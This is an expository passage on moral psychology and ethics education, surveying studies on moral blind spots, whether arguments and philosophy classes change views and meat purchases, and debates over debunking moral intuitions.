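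Most of the items on his list are also already disputed. People who eat pork, for example, have usually heard the case against it. Williams reserves the phrase "genuine blind spot" for a wrong that nobody has even raised. In a footnote, he tries to imagine one, suggesting that the two halves of the human brain might contain separate minds, one of which always has to obey the other. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) rightly calls the thought experiment fanciful, but people would probably already be discussing an example that sounded sensible.

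Because nobody can take precautions against a wrong they haven't thought of, Williams recommends general preparation. He says a society should try to speed up intellectual progress, and should save resources and avoid laws that are hard to reverse, so that it can change quickly once it discovers its mistake. He thinks this preparation would justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, though he concedes that the sacrifices might later need reversing too.

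### The amendment that would have protected slavery

One of Williams's examples of a law that is hard to reverse also helps test his claim that societies do great wrongs unknowingly. In 1861, as southern states were leaving the Union, the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment in the hope of averting a civil war. The amendment would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and prevented any later amendment from changing this. It never took effect because too few states ratified it.

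The members of Congress had access to arguments against slavery. Abolitionists had been publishing newspapers and petitions for decades, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had described it in a widely read autobiography 16 years earlier. The nearly four million people who were enslaved already knew that something was wrong. Even so, the amendment won the two-thirds majority it needed in each house.

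Those with the power to end slavery had heard the objection to it, but most did not give it enough weight. Some supporters saw nothing wrong with slavery, while others disliked it but thought that keeping the country together mattered more. The case supports Williams's view that respectable people can take part in an enormous wrong, but it gives less support to the idea that they do so because they do not notice it.

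We can't tell from one case how often this happens. If it is typical, the worst wrongs of the present are more likely to be among the complaints that most people have heard and dismissed than in anything as strange as a second mind in the brain. That narrows the search only a little, because people also rightly dismiss many complaints.

### Who decides that it is a blind spot?

Calling the past acceptance of slavery a moral blind spot is uncontroversial now because hardly anyone defends slavery. On a disputed question, anyone who uses the term is assuming that the other side is wrong. Opponents and supporters of legal abortion can each accuse the other side of failing to see a grave wrong, but neither accusation gives anyone a new reason to change their mind.

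Psychologists face the same objection when they classify behaviour as unethical. Rees and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whether deception in negotiations is wrong. The American Bar Association forbids lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but its rule can permit misleading claims about what settlement a client would accept. A lawyer who says her client won't take less than $50,000, when he would take $30,000, may feel no moral discomfort because she thinks her profession has settled the matter. A researcher who calls this ethical fading assumes that the profession is wrong to permit it.

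Researchers who use the idea of bounded ethicality partly avoid the problem by comparing people's conduct with the values those people hold. Similarly, researchers who use the game with the hidden payments don't have to decide whether a player ought to give up a dollar, because they can see that players give one up much more often when they know the consequences.

Some defenders of slavery avoided inconsistency by rejecting the principle that condemned them. Abolitionists had long pointed out that slavery contradicted the Declaration of Independence's claim that all men are created equal. In March 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, announced that his new government rested on the opposite principle. He no longer had an inconsistency to notice, so anyone who says he was still wrong has to make a moral judgement and should be willing to defend it.

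Williams's inductive argument depends on judging earlier societies wrong by present standards, which he does openly. If values merely drift, each generation will condemn its predecessors wherever the two differ, and our descendants' disapproval would not by itself show that we had made a mistake. Williams would reply that some changes, such as the end of slavery, were plainly improvements, and few people would disagree.

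Factual mistakes are easier to establish without first settling a moral dispute. Williams imagines scientists discovering that dolphins are self-aware and that certain fishing nets kill them. If a person had bought fish caught in those nets for years but already believed that killing self-aware animals unnecessarily is wrong, the discovery would give her a reason, by her own standards, to stop buying them.

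## Arguments, ethics teaching and philosophical training

The woman in Williams's example stops buying the fish because she learns a new fact about dolphins. Many moral arguments contain no new facts and are only meant to change how people think about what they already know. Haidt expects such arguments to fail unless they give the listener a new intuition, while a rationalist expects a good argument to have some effect because it is good.

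That effect could take several forms. A student who reads an essay against factory farming might come to think that eating meat is wrong. She might notice that she condemns cruelty to dogs but not to pigs, and change one view to fit the other. Or she might choose a lunch without meat. Any of these can happen without the others. Many people sincerely disapprove of factory farming but still eat chicken, and a student could make her views more consistent by deciding that cruelty to dogs is acceptable too.

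### Reading an argument

Joseph Paxton, Lyle Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) tried to change people's minds about Julie and Mark. Each participant read either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defence. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, so it is a poor guide when contraception rules children out. The weak argument was that the siblings' lovemaking adds to the amount of love in the world. Some participants had to answer immediately, and others had two minutes to think. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when people had time to think.

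If people use reasoning only to defend a judgment they have already made, two minutes of thought shouldn't make them more responsive to the quality of an opposing argument. The result, obtained with a story Haidt had made famous, therefore counted against his view.

This result has not replicated. Herec, Sykora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment with Czech students in two much larger preregistered studies. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made any difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was no greater for students who had two minutes to consider it. Czech students in the 2020s may have found the evolutionary argument less impressive than the original participants did, but that would mean the argument's effect depends heavily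 on the audience.

The same 2012 paper contained the experiment in which people solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers before judging dilemmas. The paper's entry in FORRT's replication catalogue, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two failed replications. In one, people who saw the puzzles first gave no more utilitarian responses than people who did not.

A single argument may not be enough to change someone's moral decision. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both. People who read only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was small. Most people kept their decision whichever reasons they read. Their first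 decision predicted their final one far better than their opinion of the reasons did.

People also rated the reasons for their own side more favourably, which Stanley and colleagues take as a sign of motivated reasoning. It may well be, but an impartial person would often do the same. A juror who votes to acquit because of an alibi will think the alibi is a better reason than anything the prosecution offered. The reasons may also have been familiar. If you had already thought of the man's possible excuses, reading a list of them would give you little cause to change your mind about him.

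In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2020) studied 3,001 people's positions on social and political questions. Those who kept their position often became more confident in it after reading many reasons for both sides. When people on both sides gain confidence from the same reasons, it is hard to believe that all of them weighed those reasons fairly, even though any one of them might reasonably gain confidence by finding that she could answer the opposing case.

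### Noticing an inconsistency

An opponent's argument is easier to dismiss than a conflict between two of your own beliefs. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, used such a conflict. Most people strongly agree that in matters of life and death you should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". But in the Transplant case, nearly everyone rejects killing one person and distributing their organs to save five dying patients.

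In the first experiment, 195 people online judged six short stories. For half of the participants, the last story was Transplant. Everyone then used a slider to rate their agreement with the principle about saving lives and with five other statements, included to disguise the purpose. The slider had no numbers, so participants could not easily remember and repeat an answer later. Among the 67 people who came back about six hours later, those who had read Transplant agreed less with the principle than those who had not. The effect size was 0.79 immediately after the stories and 0.59 later that day.

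Nobody had told the participants that their beliefs conflicted. In a second experiment, Horne and colleagues asked some people about the principle only after the six-hour delay, so they had no earlier rating to stay consistent with. Those who had read Transplant still agreed with the principle less than those who had not. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had not read the story would give the higher rating about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

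Only about a third of the participants finished either experiment. Those who dropped out had given similar first ratings to those who returned, which makes the problem less serious. The principle is also vague. "Whatever means necessary" might at first suggest breaking down a door or driving through a red light. Reading Transplant may have reminded people that the principle also covers killing. If so, they learned what they had agreed to but did not change their moral views. Horne and colleagues accept that some people may have first read the principle in the milder sense, but they think the mention of life and death makes the stronger reading likely.

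Participants resolved the conflict by weakening the principle and keeping their intuition that it is wrong to kill the patient. A committed utilitarian would want them to keep the principle and give up the intuition, which would be equally consistent. Noticing a conflict therefore makes people's opinions more consistent without showing which of them was mistaken. Haidt could also accept this result, since participants kept their intuition.

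Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020), in *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims*, found by contrast that a short exercise pointing out a double standard could reduce hostility. Many people hold Muslims in general partly responsible for an attack by a Muslim extremist, but do not hold themselves responsible when someone from their own group commits a massacre. In a preregistered study in Spain, people who did the exercise blamed Muslims collectively less than a comparison group did, and were less hostile to them. The difference was still there a month and a year later, and a second study replicated the benefits.

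The exercise takes about a minute. The Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *1 Minute Intervention to Reduce Prejudice Through Logic* quotes Bruneau describing a fourfold difference between the groups. Participants' answers about admitting Muslim refugees and closing mosques also became less hostile. *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims* (2018) reports that the method won a contest between many exercises, most of which failed. It may have won by chance, so the later preregistered study matters a good deal.

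The exercise worked better on people who value consistency, as one would expect if noticing the double standard changes them. But *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of research on political hostility, connects the exercise with what philosophers call standing to blame. A liar is badly placed to criticise another liar, and people who realise they are in this position tend to keep their criticism to themselves. The exercise might have made participants feel they had no right to condemn anyone, without improving their opinion of Muslims. A year is a long time for such embarrassment to last, though, which makes a real change of attitude more likely. The evidence concerns what people said about Muslims rather than how they treated them.

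Arguments of this kind may do better than lists of reasons because people make both of the conflicting judgements themselves, whereas Stanley's participants could blame a weak reason on whoever wrote it. This is only a plausible guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Trying to be consistent can also spread a bias, as it did when Uhlmann's students carried a biased first answer over to the next story.

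### A semester of moral philosophy

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. To test the effects of reasoning over a longer period, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues followed 137 students through an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (2023). They compared these students with 62 others at Princeton who were not taking the course, which helps to separate its effects from the ordinary drift in moral judgments that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found.

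At the start and end of the semester, the students rated 14 controversial practices on a scale from morally wrong to morally right. For each practice, they also rated how confident they were and how far their judgement rested on deliberation and on intuition. The researchers left out seat-belt laws and vaccine mandates because the course did not cover them and views on them did not change. The other twelve topics included abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, immigration restrictions, eating meat, and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity.

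The table shows how much more the philosophy students changed than the comparison group. Every scale had seven points.

| Measure | Extra change among philosophy students | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moral view, in either direction | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.38 |
| Reliance on deliberation | +0.58 | 0.43 to 0.74 |
| Reliance on intuition | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.06 |
| Confidence | +0.34 | 0.19 to 0.49 |

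A quarter of a point is a modest average, but it includes some complete reversals. Philosophy students were more likely than the others to switch sides on an issue, and less likely to give exactly the same answer twice. Their views changed most on eating meat and buying luxuries, and hardly at all on abortion.

More surprisingly, students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more. Those who came to rely more on deliberation did not change more, but they did become more confident, by 0.22 points for each extra point of deliberation. The largest changes came from students who had relied heavily on intuition at first and hardly at all by the end. Oktar and colleagues conclude that the arguments worked mainly by giving students reason to distrust their intuitions. This fits neither side of the old debate between rationalists and intuitionists well. A strict rationalist would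 expect extra deliberation to predict the changes, and Oktar and colleagues think a strict intuitionist would expect the students with the weakest intuitions to change most.

The link with intuition is statistically clear but small. Each one-point drop in reliance on intuition went with only 0.04 points more change in view. It is also uncertain whether the drop or the change in view came first. A student who used to find meat-eating obviously fine, and now condemns it because of an argument she heard in class, will probably report that her view rests less on intuition, but that lower rating would be a result of changing her mind, not the cause. The ratings are also students' own accounts of where their judgements came from, and people can be badly wrong about that, as Nisbett and Schachter's participants were about the shocks.

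Oktar and colleagues tried to directly change how much philosophy students relied on intuition. Half of the students spent part of their weekly discussions reflecting on how intuition can bias judgement, while the rest reflected on that week's course material. The exercise made almost no difference. It may have been too weak, or the groups too small, but the result leaves the proposed explanation without experimental support.

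Students had also chosen whether to take philosophy, but this probably doesn't explain the results, because the two groups started with similar views and scored similarly on questionnaires about open-mindedness and thinking style. Students don't seem to have just copied each other or their teacher either. On meat and luxuries, where views moved most, the class began fairly united and became more divided. The instructor kept his opinions private and disagreed with some of the shifts.

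The course therefore changed opinions, but the researchers did not test whether the new opinions were less sensitive to wording or more consistent with each other. They counted changes in either direction equally, so a student who adopted a worse view of immigration added as much to the average as one who adopted a better view.

Courses in professional ethics usually aim to teach particular answers. Oktar and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found an average effect of 0.29 for business ethics courses and 0.48 for courses in research ethics. Afterwards, students noticed more ethical issues and gave more of the answers their field considers appropriate. Noticing more issues would be valuable, since people easily overlook them, but some students may only have learned what to write in an ethics test. Hardly any of the research measured conduct. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*,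 Schwitzgebel (2013) found two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on donations to student charities. They suggested no overall effect on behaviour, though he thought there was too little evidence to draw any conclusion.

### From the seminar to the cafeteria

To test whether arguments change conduct, Schwitzgebel worked with Peter Singer, the best-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet. Singer and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after a class on the subject, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. They chose meat partly because cafeteria receipts record what people buy. They also thought that most philosophers who write about factory farming agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, and that any students who changed would therefore probably change in the same direction.

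In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by James Rachels against eating meat, and the other read a short article by Singer against spending money on luxuries. Each group then discussed its article for 50 minutes. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% of the other group.

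The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 food purchases by 495 of the students, who did not know that anyone would study their purchases. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group but stayed at 52% in the other group, contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction.

A second measure showed no effect. The researchers had paid for $10 vouchers at a campus restaurant with a good choice of vegan food, and 10% of the students who used one bought a vegetarian or vegan meal, whichever article they had read. Only a third of the vouchers were used, though, so a difference of around six percentage points could have gone undetected.

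It was also unclear how much of the change came from the argument. Everyone who led a discussion on meat was a vegetarian, and a third of the students in those groups had watched all of an optional film containing factory farm footage. The discussion leaders seem to have mattered, since 59% of one leader's students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, compared with 27% of another's.

In the follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), 730 students read Rachels's article and joined discussions whose leaders had a variety of diets. About half of the groups began with the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it. The film made no detectable difference, as 51% of students who saw it agreed, compared with 56% of those who did not. Opinions shifted even in groups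 whose leader admitted to eating meat. So the shift required neither disturbing pictures nor a vegetarian teacher, although all the students knew that a philosophy professor had sent the questionnaire.

Meat purchases fell again among students in the classes and stayed the same among other students. The table includes a similar experiment by Jalil and co-workers (2020), who taught economics students for about 55 minutes about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet.

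| Students | Purchases with meat before teaching | Purchases with meat after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| First Riverside study, meat article | 52% | 45% |
| First Riverside study, luxuries article | 52% | 52% |
| Second Riverside study, meat article | 51% | 42% |
| Jalil and co-workers, climate and health | 58% | 54% |

(The Riverside figures are for purchases of at least $4.99, and the last row is for all lunches and dinners.)

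The second Riverside study had purchase data for only 113 of the students who took the classes, so the nine-point drop is a rough estimate. But three experiments at two universities found changes in the same direction, and none relied on students' own reports of their diets. This is much better evidence of changed conduct than anything else in the research on ethics teaching. The change is small, as one would expect from a single class, and it may be temporary. Jalil's team followed 215 students for an academic year, and by the end those who had heard about climate and health were eating about as much meat as before.

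Students may also have influenced each other. At the end of each class in the second Riverside study, the discussion leader left the room so that students could pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. 39% made the pledge, but the share in each group ranged from 5% to 79%. One leader reported that before she could leave, a student stood up and announced plans to pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. Everyone had been assigned the same article, so its argument alone can't explain such a wide range. Some of the variation probably comes from what Haidt calls social persuasion, in which people adopt the views of those around them without needing reasons.

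Singer's own article on luxuries was less successful. In the first study, students who read it were less inclined to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries than students who read about meat (d = 0.25). Singer's readers may have resented the criticism, or they may have noticed that he counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury and answered more honestly about what they would give up.

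### Are philosophers' judgements steadier?

If a few weeks of philosophy can change students' opinions, a career in it might make someone's judgements more reliable. One way to check is to look for order effects. People who judge Footbridge first tend to judge Switch more harshly than people who start with Switch, although the facts of Switch are the same. Professional philosophers often know both cases well, so they should be able to resist this influence if anyone can.

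Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. They used trolley-style cases, pairs that contrast acting with failing to act, and pairs in which two people behave equally badly but only one happens to cause harm. The order of the cases affected all three groups' judgments to a similar extent, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Like Uhlmann's students, the philosophers seem to have favoured a principle that suited the verdicts they had just given, even though those verdicts depended partly on the order of the cases.

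In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers show order effects because they answer too quickly or take a survey less seriously than their work. They made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case or different ways of describing it. This did not reduce the order effects, and philosophers still responded differently to the disease problem when it was worded in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. Those who said they already had a stable opinion or specialised in the issue were no less affected.

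Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann reached a somewhat more favourable conclusion about ethicists in 2022, after testing ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases. Expertise may therefore protect against particular mistakes without making judgements more stable in general.

An order effect isn't always a sign of carelessness. Horne's participants thought less of a principle after reading Transplant, and a philosopher who has just considered Footbridge may see something in Switch she would otherwise have missed. But a specialist has had years to compare the two cases and should not need the reminder. These experiments also provide little evidence about the slower work of philosophy, in which people publish an argument and colleagues spend years criticizing it. They test how a philosopher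 judges a case when it is put in front of her, which is how most people face moral decisions.

### How ethics professors behave

Schwitzgebel had expected the meat class to fail because of what he and Joshua Rust had found about ethics professors. In a series of studies, including a large survey published in 2014, they compared ethicists with other professors on many kinds of behaviour. The list in the second meat study includes giving to charity, donating blood, replying to students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers, being rude at conferences, stealing library books, and joining the Nazi party in 1930s Germany. The ethicists behaved no better on any of these measures, and colleagues did not rate them as morally better people.

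The gap between opinion and conduct was particularly wide for eating meat. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say it is morally bad, but they reported eating meat at about the same rate.

These comparisons can't show how ethicists would have behaved if they had chosen another field. People who find it hard to behave well might be drawn to ethics, and studying it might bring them up to average. Much of what ethicists study also has little to do with the behaviour on the list. Specialising in the meaning of moral language, for example, gives no one a professional reason to answer emails faster. But if thinking hard about right and wrong made people much better in general, as many assume, some sign of it should have appeared somewhere on such a long list.

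Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in 2019 with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, on which ethicists held stricter views and reported acting on them. This result fits the Riverside receipts better than the American survey does. Eating meat may be unusual because people who accept the argument against it have one specific thing to do and several chances a day to do it. People who accept an argument for being more generous or considerate still have to work out when it applies.

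The American professors are still a puzzle, since they had presumably heard far more about the ethics of meat than the students who spent 50 minutes on Rachels's article. The researchers measured the students' purchases within weeks of the class, while most of the professors had probably known the arguments for years. Some professors may have given up meat for a while when they first read the case against it, then started eating it again while still believing it was wrong.

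## Whether moral intuitions deserve trust

Oktar and colleagues concluded that the Princeton philosophy course changed students' views mainly by giving them reason to distrust their intuitions. Whether it was a good reason is partly an ethical question, because an experiment that shows what causes a judgement doesn't show on its own that the judgement is wrong.

Some philosophers think such experiments can still form part of the case against an intuition. Their argument goes roughly like this:

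1. Some moral intuitions respond to features that do not matter morally, such as whether someone kills by pushing a person or by pulling a switch.
2. An intuition that responds to such features is unreliable.
3. We should give unreliable intuitions little weight.
4. So we should give these intuitions little weight.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because its explanation of why people hold a belief gives no reason to think the belief is true. It does not show that the belief is false. If you learn that you distrust a colleague only because he looks like a boy who bullied you at school, you have lost your reason for distrusting him, but he may still be dishonest.

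### Killing by hand, by pole and by trapdoor

Peter Singer offered an evolutionary version of this argument in 2005, which *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) quotes. For most of our history, people lived in small groups and could attack each other only at close range, for example by strangling someone or hitting them with a stone. Singer thinks we therefore developed an immediate emotional response to this kind of violence, which throwing a railway switch does not provoke. He sees no moral importance in whether a way of killing was available a million years ago, and concludes that we should ignore the feeling that makes Footbridge seem worse than Switch.

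Testing whether pushing affects people's judgements now is easier than testing a story about what our ancestors felt. In 2009 Greene and his colleagues gave separate groups different versions of Footbridge. The figures come from Greene's *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), a reply he labelled a work in progress.

| How the man falls onto the track | Share who accept the sacrifice |
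|---|---|
| Someone pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Someone pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Someone opens a trapdoor, using a switch beside him | 59% |
| Someone opens a trapdoor, using a switch away from the bridge | 63% |

In all four versions, the man's body stops the trolley, so he is used as a means. Whether the killer touched him or stood further away made almost no difference to people's judgments. They mainly responded to whether the killer's own muscles moved the victim, which Greene calls personal force. This gap remained after the researchers measured and controlled for people's doubts about whether the plan would work.

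Hardly anyone, whatever their moral theory, would defend the principle that killing a man with a pole is much worse than killing him with a trapdoor. This is good evidence that a morally irrelevant feature affects some intuitions, but it doesn't show which intuitions are mistaken. Dale and Gawronski (2022) point out in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that people may be too sensitive to force when they imagine pushing, or not sensitive enough when they imagine using a switch. Greene accepts this. Opening a trapdoor kills a man just as surely as shoving him does, and someone who opens it calmly might see more clearly what he was doing if he had to use his hands.

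### Familiar problems and new ones

To show that the reaction to pushing is the mistake, Greene needs a more general account of when intuitions go wrong. He gives one in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2015, first published in 2014), which argues that moral psychology favours theories that judge acts by their consequences.

Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings work well for the kinds of picture the manufacturer expected people to take. Our automatic moral responses come from trial and error, whether our own, our culture's or our ancestors'. Greene expects them to serve us well when that experience is adequate, and badly when a problem is fundamentally new, as with climate change and global poverty. Most people feel they must save a child drowning in front of them, but feel much less obligation to a stranger on another continent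 whose life they could save at little cost. Greene thinks this is because humans did not evolve in a world where they could help anyone so far away.

So far the argument supports only careful thinking about new problems. To reach a conclusion about moral theories, Greene adds that deontological judgements come from the automatic settings and utilitarian judgements from the manual mode. He infers that we should put more trust in utilitarian judgements when a problem is new.

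This added premise is the weakest part of the argument. The two-response experiments gave little evidence that people must deliberate to reach a utilitarian response, and Greene himself now accepts that neither response is reliably faster. Dale and Gawronski argue that research with the CNI model also counts against the premise. Thomson's defence of the man on the footbridge is a clear case of manual-mode reasoning.

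It is also hard to say which problems are new. Greene calls climate change new because nobody has ever solved a problem like it. But someone who thinks it is wrong to dump rubbish on a neighbour's land may see climate change as the same wrong on a larger scale. We would have to make a moral judgement before we could settle whether the two are alike in the ways that matter.

Greene doesn't want people to use manual mode all the time, and he thinks it is good that we can usually keep promises and look after our children without working out whether we should. Freiman argues in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* that even people who accept a utilitarian standard have reason to rely on intuition in their personal conduct. It would be hard to make plans with a friend who recalculated the benefits of every promise before keeping it.

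### Does the psychology do any work?

Berker's main objection is that the debunking argument depends on a moral judgment that no experiment supports, namely that it makes no moral difference how close the killer is to the victim. Once we make that judgment, he says, it is irrelevant whether the intuition comes from an emotional part of the brain, or from one process rather than two. The argument would be just as convincing without any mention of emotion.

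He also doesn't think we can discredit an intuition just by showing that it is emotional, since many philosophers regard emotions as a way of discovering what matters. We can't assume that a quick emotional response is an unreliable shortcut either, because ethics, unlike arithmetic, has no agreed answers to check it against.

Berker imagines the best result a brain scanner could produce. Suppose the same region became active whenever people made a certain mistake in logic and whenever they had the intuition that killing babies is wrong. Nobody would start killing babies because of this result. We would use it only as a guide to look for the same mistake in our thinking about infanticide, and if we found it, the mistake itself would be our reason to change our minds.

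Greene replies with an example about juries. Research indicates that the defendant's race affects jury decisions in death penalty cases. To conclude that any of these decisions is unfair, we also need the moral claim that race ought to be irrelevant. The moral claim isn't enough by itself, because juries could have been ignoring race all along. Since the conclusion depends on both, it would be absurd to say that the research contributed nothing to it.

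This is a good defence of psychology, though not of neuroscience in particular. Without the experiment with the pole and the trapdoor, few people would have known how strongly personal force affects their judgements, but the researchers didn't need a brain scanner to find out. Greene largely concedes this. He says brain research matters to his argument only because it supports his dual-process theory, which other evidence could support instead.

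The example also suggests that the conclusion should be modest. If we learned that juries were racially biased, we would want to review the verdicts that race may have influenced, but we would not conclude that every defendant was innocent or that murder should be legal. Similarly, the experiment gives us reason to doubt that pushing is much worse than opening a trapdoor. But about four people in ten still rejected the sacrifice when it involved a trapdoor, and personal force can't explain their judgement. Many deontological judgements, such as those about lying and breaking promises, don't involve physical force.

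### Do utilitarian intuitions fare any better?

If evolution gives us reason to distrust some moral intuitions, it may give us reason to distrust others too. Singer suggested that utilitarian intuitions do not seem to be a product of evolution, which Berker finds hard to believe. Guy Kahane made a similar objection in 2011. Evolution can probably explain why people think suffering is bad and care about the welfare of others, and utilitarians need those beliefs. Richard Joyce, whom Berker discusses, goes further and argues that evolution leaves all our moral judgements unjustified, including the judgement that it is better to save five people than one.

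Greene's reply relies more on the experiment than on evolution. People who decide by counting lives know what they are counting, and the number is the same whether the killer uses a pole or a trapdoor. Something other than counting must therefore make people judge the two versions differently.

A standard can exclude irrelevant factors and still miss relevant ones. A teacher who marks essays purely by length will never be biased by a student's handwriting, but length is still a bad standard. Berker notes that a deontologist could accuse utilitarians of a similar mistake, because they add up benefits across people as if it made no difference who bears the burdens. This returns us to the old dispute between deontology and utilitarianism.

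Greene also argues that deontology depends on intuition more than utilitarianism does. The most persuasive objections to utilitarianism are cases like Transplant, in which the theory recommends something that seems terrible. Evidence that our intuitions are unreliable weakens those objections, but he says it threatens deontology more, because deontologists build their theories to fit intuitions about cases. He is right that much of the trolley literature does this. But the experiments weaken an objection only if they explain away the particular intuition behind it, and few people who object to Transplant would change their minds if a machine removed the organs.

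The brain damage studies also pose a problem for Greene's argument. He uses patients with ventromedial damage as evidence that emotion produces deontological responses, and then advises us to give those emotions less weight. Berker points out that many such patients make disastrous decisions in their own lives. Greene could answer that he wants people to overrule some feelings on some occasions, not to lose them, but that makes it more important to know which feelings to overrule and when.

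### Surviving a change of wording

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong makes a broader argument, which applies to both utilitarian and deontological intuitions. He argues that if the wording or order of cases can change an intuition, the intuition is unreliable in those circumstances. Because this happens often, and we ought to know it does, he thinks we are not justified in trusting such intuitions without supporting them with further reasoning. He is arguing against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs need no such support.

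Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the reliability of moral intuitions depends on how likely the framing is to change someone's answer. Hardly any belief comes from a perfectly reliable process, and we still trust our eyes despite a few optical illusions.

Demaree-Cotton discusses an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which Nick sells Kathy a car and lies to her about a likely defect. When people read first that the two were strangers and then that they were friends, 88% judged it worse to deceive a friend than a stranger. In the reverse order, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concludes that a person chosen at random had a 78% chance of giving the same answer in either order. Across the studies she examined, about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same.

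McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) cite that overall figure in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* but object to how she reached it. A difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the car experiment, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could have answered differently and produced the same percentages. Her 22% is therefore a minimum, though 46% is unlikely because it requires everyone who could have moved against the trend to do so.

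McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 people, on one kind of framing effect, in which researchers describe the same outcome as either a gain or a loss, such as lives saved or lives lost. In the studies that compared separate groups, the average effect was 0.50, but it fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. If half of a group would approve under one wording, an effect of 0.22 means about 60% would approve under the other. The effect is real but smaller than the famous disease problem might lead people to expect.

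Researchers have to give the same people both framings to find out how many individuals change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the case against some moral judgements. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that even if people's verdicts are fairly stable, framing affects how strongly they hold them, which is a problem for philosophers who treat strong intuitions as better evidence than weak ones.

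An average of 80% can also hide large differences between cases. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online forum post surveying the experiments, finds that order effects are probably real but that some cases are resistant to them. No sequence of stories is likely to persuade people that murder for fun is acceptable. Framing effects are therefore a better reason to doubt our intuitions about difficult cases than to doubt all of them.

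As McDonald and colleagues say, whether 80% is good enough depends on the stakes. You might accept a one-in-five chance that the wording had decided your opinion of a character in a novel, but not that it had decided you to report a colleague to the police. Stability also doesn't show that a judgement is right, since a fanatic's judgements may be perfectly stable.

Joshua May used a similar point about the size of effects in 2018 to defend ordinary moral judgement. He argued that to discredit a large class of moral judgements, critics must find an influence that is both substantial and morally irrelevant, and that most of their candidates are either too weak or morally relevant. The disgusting taste of a tonic is irrelevant but has almost no influence. Whether a death is a means or a side effect has more influence, but many philosophers think it is relevant. May also thinks that reasoning,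 much of it quick and unconscious, shapes moral judgement far more than sceptics allow. Personal force is the best counterexample to his claim about influences, since it nearly halves approval in Greene's experiment and is very hard to defend as morally relevant, though it affects a rather narrow set of judgements.

### Intuition as a learned skill

The philosopher Peter Railton offered a more positive defence in 2014. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) retells his main example, in which a defence lawyer at a murder trial has strong evidence but senses, without knowing exactly why, that she is losing the jury. She abandons her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Her intuition came from years of experience with juries, much as a chess master can see a good move from experience before he can explain it.

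Railton thinks many moral intuitions are like this. People who condemn Julie and Mark may be unable to give a reason that satisfies an interviewer, but they may have learned, from their own lives and from others, that such an experiment puts a family relationship at serious risk. Hanno Sauer adds that reasoning can educate intuitions, as it did for Pizarro and Bloom's vegetarian at the butcher's window.

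Not all experience produces skill, though. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had long emphasised the failures of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had long emphasised its successes, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the person must have had a chance to learn its regularities. Greene describes the requirements for moral learning slightly differently, as good data and good training.

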